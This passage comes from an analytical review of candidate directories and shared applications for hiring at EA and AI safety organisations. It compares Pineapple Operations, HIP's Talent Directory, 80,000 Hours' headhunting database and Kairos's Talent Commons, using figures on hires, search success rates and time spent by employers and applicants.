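For finance and legal jobs, ordinary recruitment agencies probably reach many more qualified people than an EA directory could. Junior remote jobs are fairly easy to fill without a directory, and good heads of operations are unlikely to be listed in one.

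A directory is more useful when the right person knows the field but is unknown to the employer. It also suits jobs that are too small or too urgent for a full search. The recruiter who wrote for Good Structures typically spends 50–60 hours on hiring someone to report to them, and expects colleagues to spend about as many between them. An assistant who works five hours a week would take about five months to work those 100–120 hours. Hiring a part-time assistant may take less time than that, but a client could still sensibly accept a slightly worse match from a directory to avoid a long search.

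In principle, a directory could also bring in experienced organisers from other movements, whose job titles make them hard to search for, but someone would have to recruit them. Pineapple relied on candidates to sign themselves up, which favours people who already read the EA Forum.

When a job needs both experience and knowledge of the field, training is more likely to help than a directory. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that trains people for AI safety work, argues that a lack of generalists has become the field's biggest talent gap, and it has started a residency for them. Its view isn't independent of the review, since one of its directors gave feedback on it, and Kairos benefits if funders believe the gap exists. Still, it has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for two years of work, so at least one large funder found its plans convincing.

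### A much larger directory

The directory most comparable to Pineapple is run by High Impact Professionals (HIP), which helps mid-career and senior people move into jobs where they can do more good. According to HIP's *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers*, the directory launched in April 2023 with about 600 candidates, and more than 20 organisations were already using it.

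| | Pineapple Operations | HIP's Talent Directory |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Operations, and later marketing, communications and fundraising | Professional jobs of any kind, plus board seats, volunteering and co-founding |
| People listed | More than 180 (January 2023) | More than 4,500 (2025) |
| Who can search it | Anyone | Anyone can see a public version; approved recruiters see more |
| Vetting | None | Some entries show that the person did well in another employer's hiring round |

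HIP's entries were more detailed from the start. They included how many staff and how much money a candidate had managed, which would be useful to anyone hiring a head of operations. Recruiters can also filter candidates by experience, location, familiarity with EA and the causes they care about.

The directory has led to few confirmed hires for its size. High Impact Professionals (2024) knew of 12 people hired through it. By the end of that year, the directory listed more than 3,000 people, and 194 organisations were recruiting from it. In September 2025, High Impact Professionals reported 22 confirmed hires from more than 4,000 profiles, or about one for every 180 people. Even if each hire was at a different organisation, at least 172 of the 194 had no confirmed hire.

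HIP's count is probably too low because HIP often hears about hires months later, if at all. The 22 hires also span all causes and job types, so only some would have been in operations, and fewer still in AI safety. Pineapple's ratio was much higher, but its count wasn't limited to hires made through its list.

HIP also runs a six-week career course, which has had much better results than the directory. HIP says that 43 of the roughly 130 people who took the course in 2024, about a third, had moved into high-impact careers by September 2025. The course attracts people who are serious about changing jobs, and some of them would have moved without it, so the difference in results overstates the effect of the teaching. HIP also later removed a few career changes from its records because they hadn't worked out. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many people need more help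 than a directory listing provides.

HIP estimates the value of a directory hire from the job's impact over at most two and a half years, discounted for the chance that the hire would have happened anyway. It also records time saved in hiring, but finds that this is usually worth little compared with the job's impact. Pineapple's stated aim was to save time, but if HIP is right, a directory is valuable mainly when it changes who gets the job.

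One forum commenter said that to fill a mid-level or senior communications job, they might take 10 to 15 leads from HIP's directory, interview a handful and make an offer. They didn't think most jobs required a more thorough search.

### Why 16,000 names aren't enough

80,000 Hours combines a database with headhunters, which is closer to the personalised service that Pineapple gave up in October 2022. De Santis explains in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that a hiring manager describes the person they want, an AI system searches more than 16,000 candidates, and a headhunter refines the results. The service works only for organisations trying to make advanced AI go well, and has helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

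80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, a job advertisement from August 2026, has the best figures on how often a database contains the right person. In the previous quarter, its headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted the suggested candidates more than 2,000 times. 80,000 Hours estimates that the person who gets the job is among its suggestions about one time in six. Roughly half of the people hired were never in the database, and for the most important searches the share was closer to two-thirds.

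If half of all hires are in the database and the headhunters suggest a sixth of all hires, they suggest only about one in three of the hires they could have found there (1/6 ÷ 1/2). 80,000 Hours says they miss the others because they know too little about people's experience, strengths and interests, much of which isn't on a CV.

The figures cover research and policy jobs as well as operations, so the rate for operations could be better or worse. The headhunters also may not have caused all the hires in the one-in-six estimate, since some candidates may have applied on their own. But the database is about 90 times the size of Pineapple's in January 2023 and has paid staff to search it, and it still lacks half the people employers choose. A small list that candidates fill in themselves would probably miss many more.

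80,000 Hours sees this as a reason to invest in its database. It was offering £112,000–130,000 a year in London for someone to find more candidates and gather better information about them. That salary is more than ten times what Agarwalla had hoped to raise for Pineapple.

### Could employers share what they learn?

Employers learn a lot about candidates from tests and interviews but mostly don't share it. In late 2025, the candidate whose February 2026 post mentioned Pineapple applied for similar operations jobs at five organisations doing AI-related work. They answered much the same questions each time, but couldn't paste in their old answers because the word limits differed. Twice, an employer cancelled the job after the candidate had reached the end of the process. Whenever a form offered to pass their application on to other organisations, they agreed, but no one ever contacted them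 as a result.

They estimated how much time applicants spend on initial forms. If 300 people apply for a job and each spends 30 minutes on the first form, that takes 150 hours, or 750 hours across five similar jobs. With 400 applicants per job spending 45 minutes each, the five jobs would take 1,500 hours, before any tests or interviews. These numbers are assumed, but the review's reports of hundreds of applicants make them plausible.

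They proposed a shared application, as the August 2022 proposal had. They thought Pineapple's database was useful but didn't coordinate employers running similar searches or preserve what those employers had learned. In the shared application, each candidate would have a private profile with answers to common questions and a record of how far they had got in earlier hiring rounds. It would also include brief comments on their tests if the candidate and the employer agreed.

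They also conceded that the number of jobs might be the real limit. If the same 300 people applied for all five jobs, a shared form could cut the 750 hours to about 150, but at least 295 of them would still not get one.

Someone whose company had run several dozen hiring rounds replied that they had looked into building such a system the year before. They surveyed several dozen organisations, and about 20 said they would use it, at least for operations. Employers were happy to recruit from a shared pool but didn't want to depend on it. They would still advertise, partly to get a more varied set of candidates, and want people to go through their own process. Many also shared the earlier worry about mistakes in a central assessment.

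The recruiter estimated from the employers' answers that a shared application with some vetting would save them 500–1,350 hours a year in total. A shared form alone might save half as much. Running the system would take more hours than it saved, because an easy, general form would attract many people who didn't suit any of the jobs. Split among about 20 organisations, even the highest estimate is under 70 hours each, which is less than Good Structures' figures imply for a single hire.

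This estimate leaves out the candidates' time. In the February example, applicants could save up to 600 hours across five jobs, so a shared form might be worthwhile overall. But employers would have to adopt it, and as the recruiter pointed out, they are mostly trying to save their own time. Another commenter suggested starting with a pool of partly vetted candidates, which employers could use without giving up their own forms.

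HIP already offers something similar. *More Sharing of Top Candidates* (Friedrich, 2025) describes how employers can send rejected finalists a private link to join HIP's directory as "Top Candidates". By September 2025, more than 200 people from the hiring rounds of over 40 organisations had done so. Friedrich, who runs HIP, hadn't heard of any hires through the feature. She explained that most of these candidates had joined only that year, that many employers didn't know about the feature, and that news of hires arrives late. Her explanation is reasonable, but the results so far don't support the idea that another employer's endorsement is enough to make a directory work.

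Employers may also be getting the same information informally. The recruiter who had explored a shared application received three to five requests for candidates' names each month, and usually shared those of runners-up who had agreed to be referred. This works well for candidates who have already impressed a well-connected recruiter.

A hiring manager without such contacts has a slower route. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, lists the steps for getting names from another organisation's applicants:

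1. Find the right person to contact there.
2. Ask for the list.
3. Wait for them to share their spreadsheet.
4. Search it by hand.
5. Export the promising names to another system.

After this, the candidates still have to fill in a new application. A thorough employer might have to repeat the process many times, since the *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* includes separate records at BlueDot, Successif, Arkose, Catalyze and many other organisations. One reader suggested that Singh ask for access to HIP's directory, which by then had existed for more than three years. Another recommended Talent Commons, a shared database that Kairos was testing, and neither reader mentioned Pineapple.

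Talent Commons would let training programmes and other organisations pool information about their participants and job applicants. Candidates could see everything in their profiles, add to it or opt out. Kairos was piloting it in 2026 with several organisations in the US, and wants it to become the usual place to look for hires.

A candidate directory may do less for operations than for research. In its job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations*, Kairos says that 80,000 Hours already handles senior headhunting well, but that nobody does the same for junior people. Kairos plans to fill that gap, drawing largely on its research fellowship, which takes more than 400 people per round. Some fellows may prefer operations, but few are likely to be the experienced managers whom employers find hardest to hire. Kairos also hopes to add unified applications to Talent Commons, and gives research programmes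 as its example.
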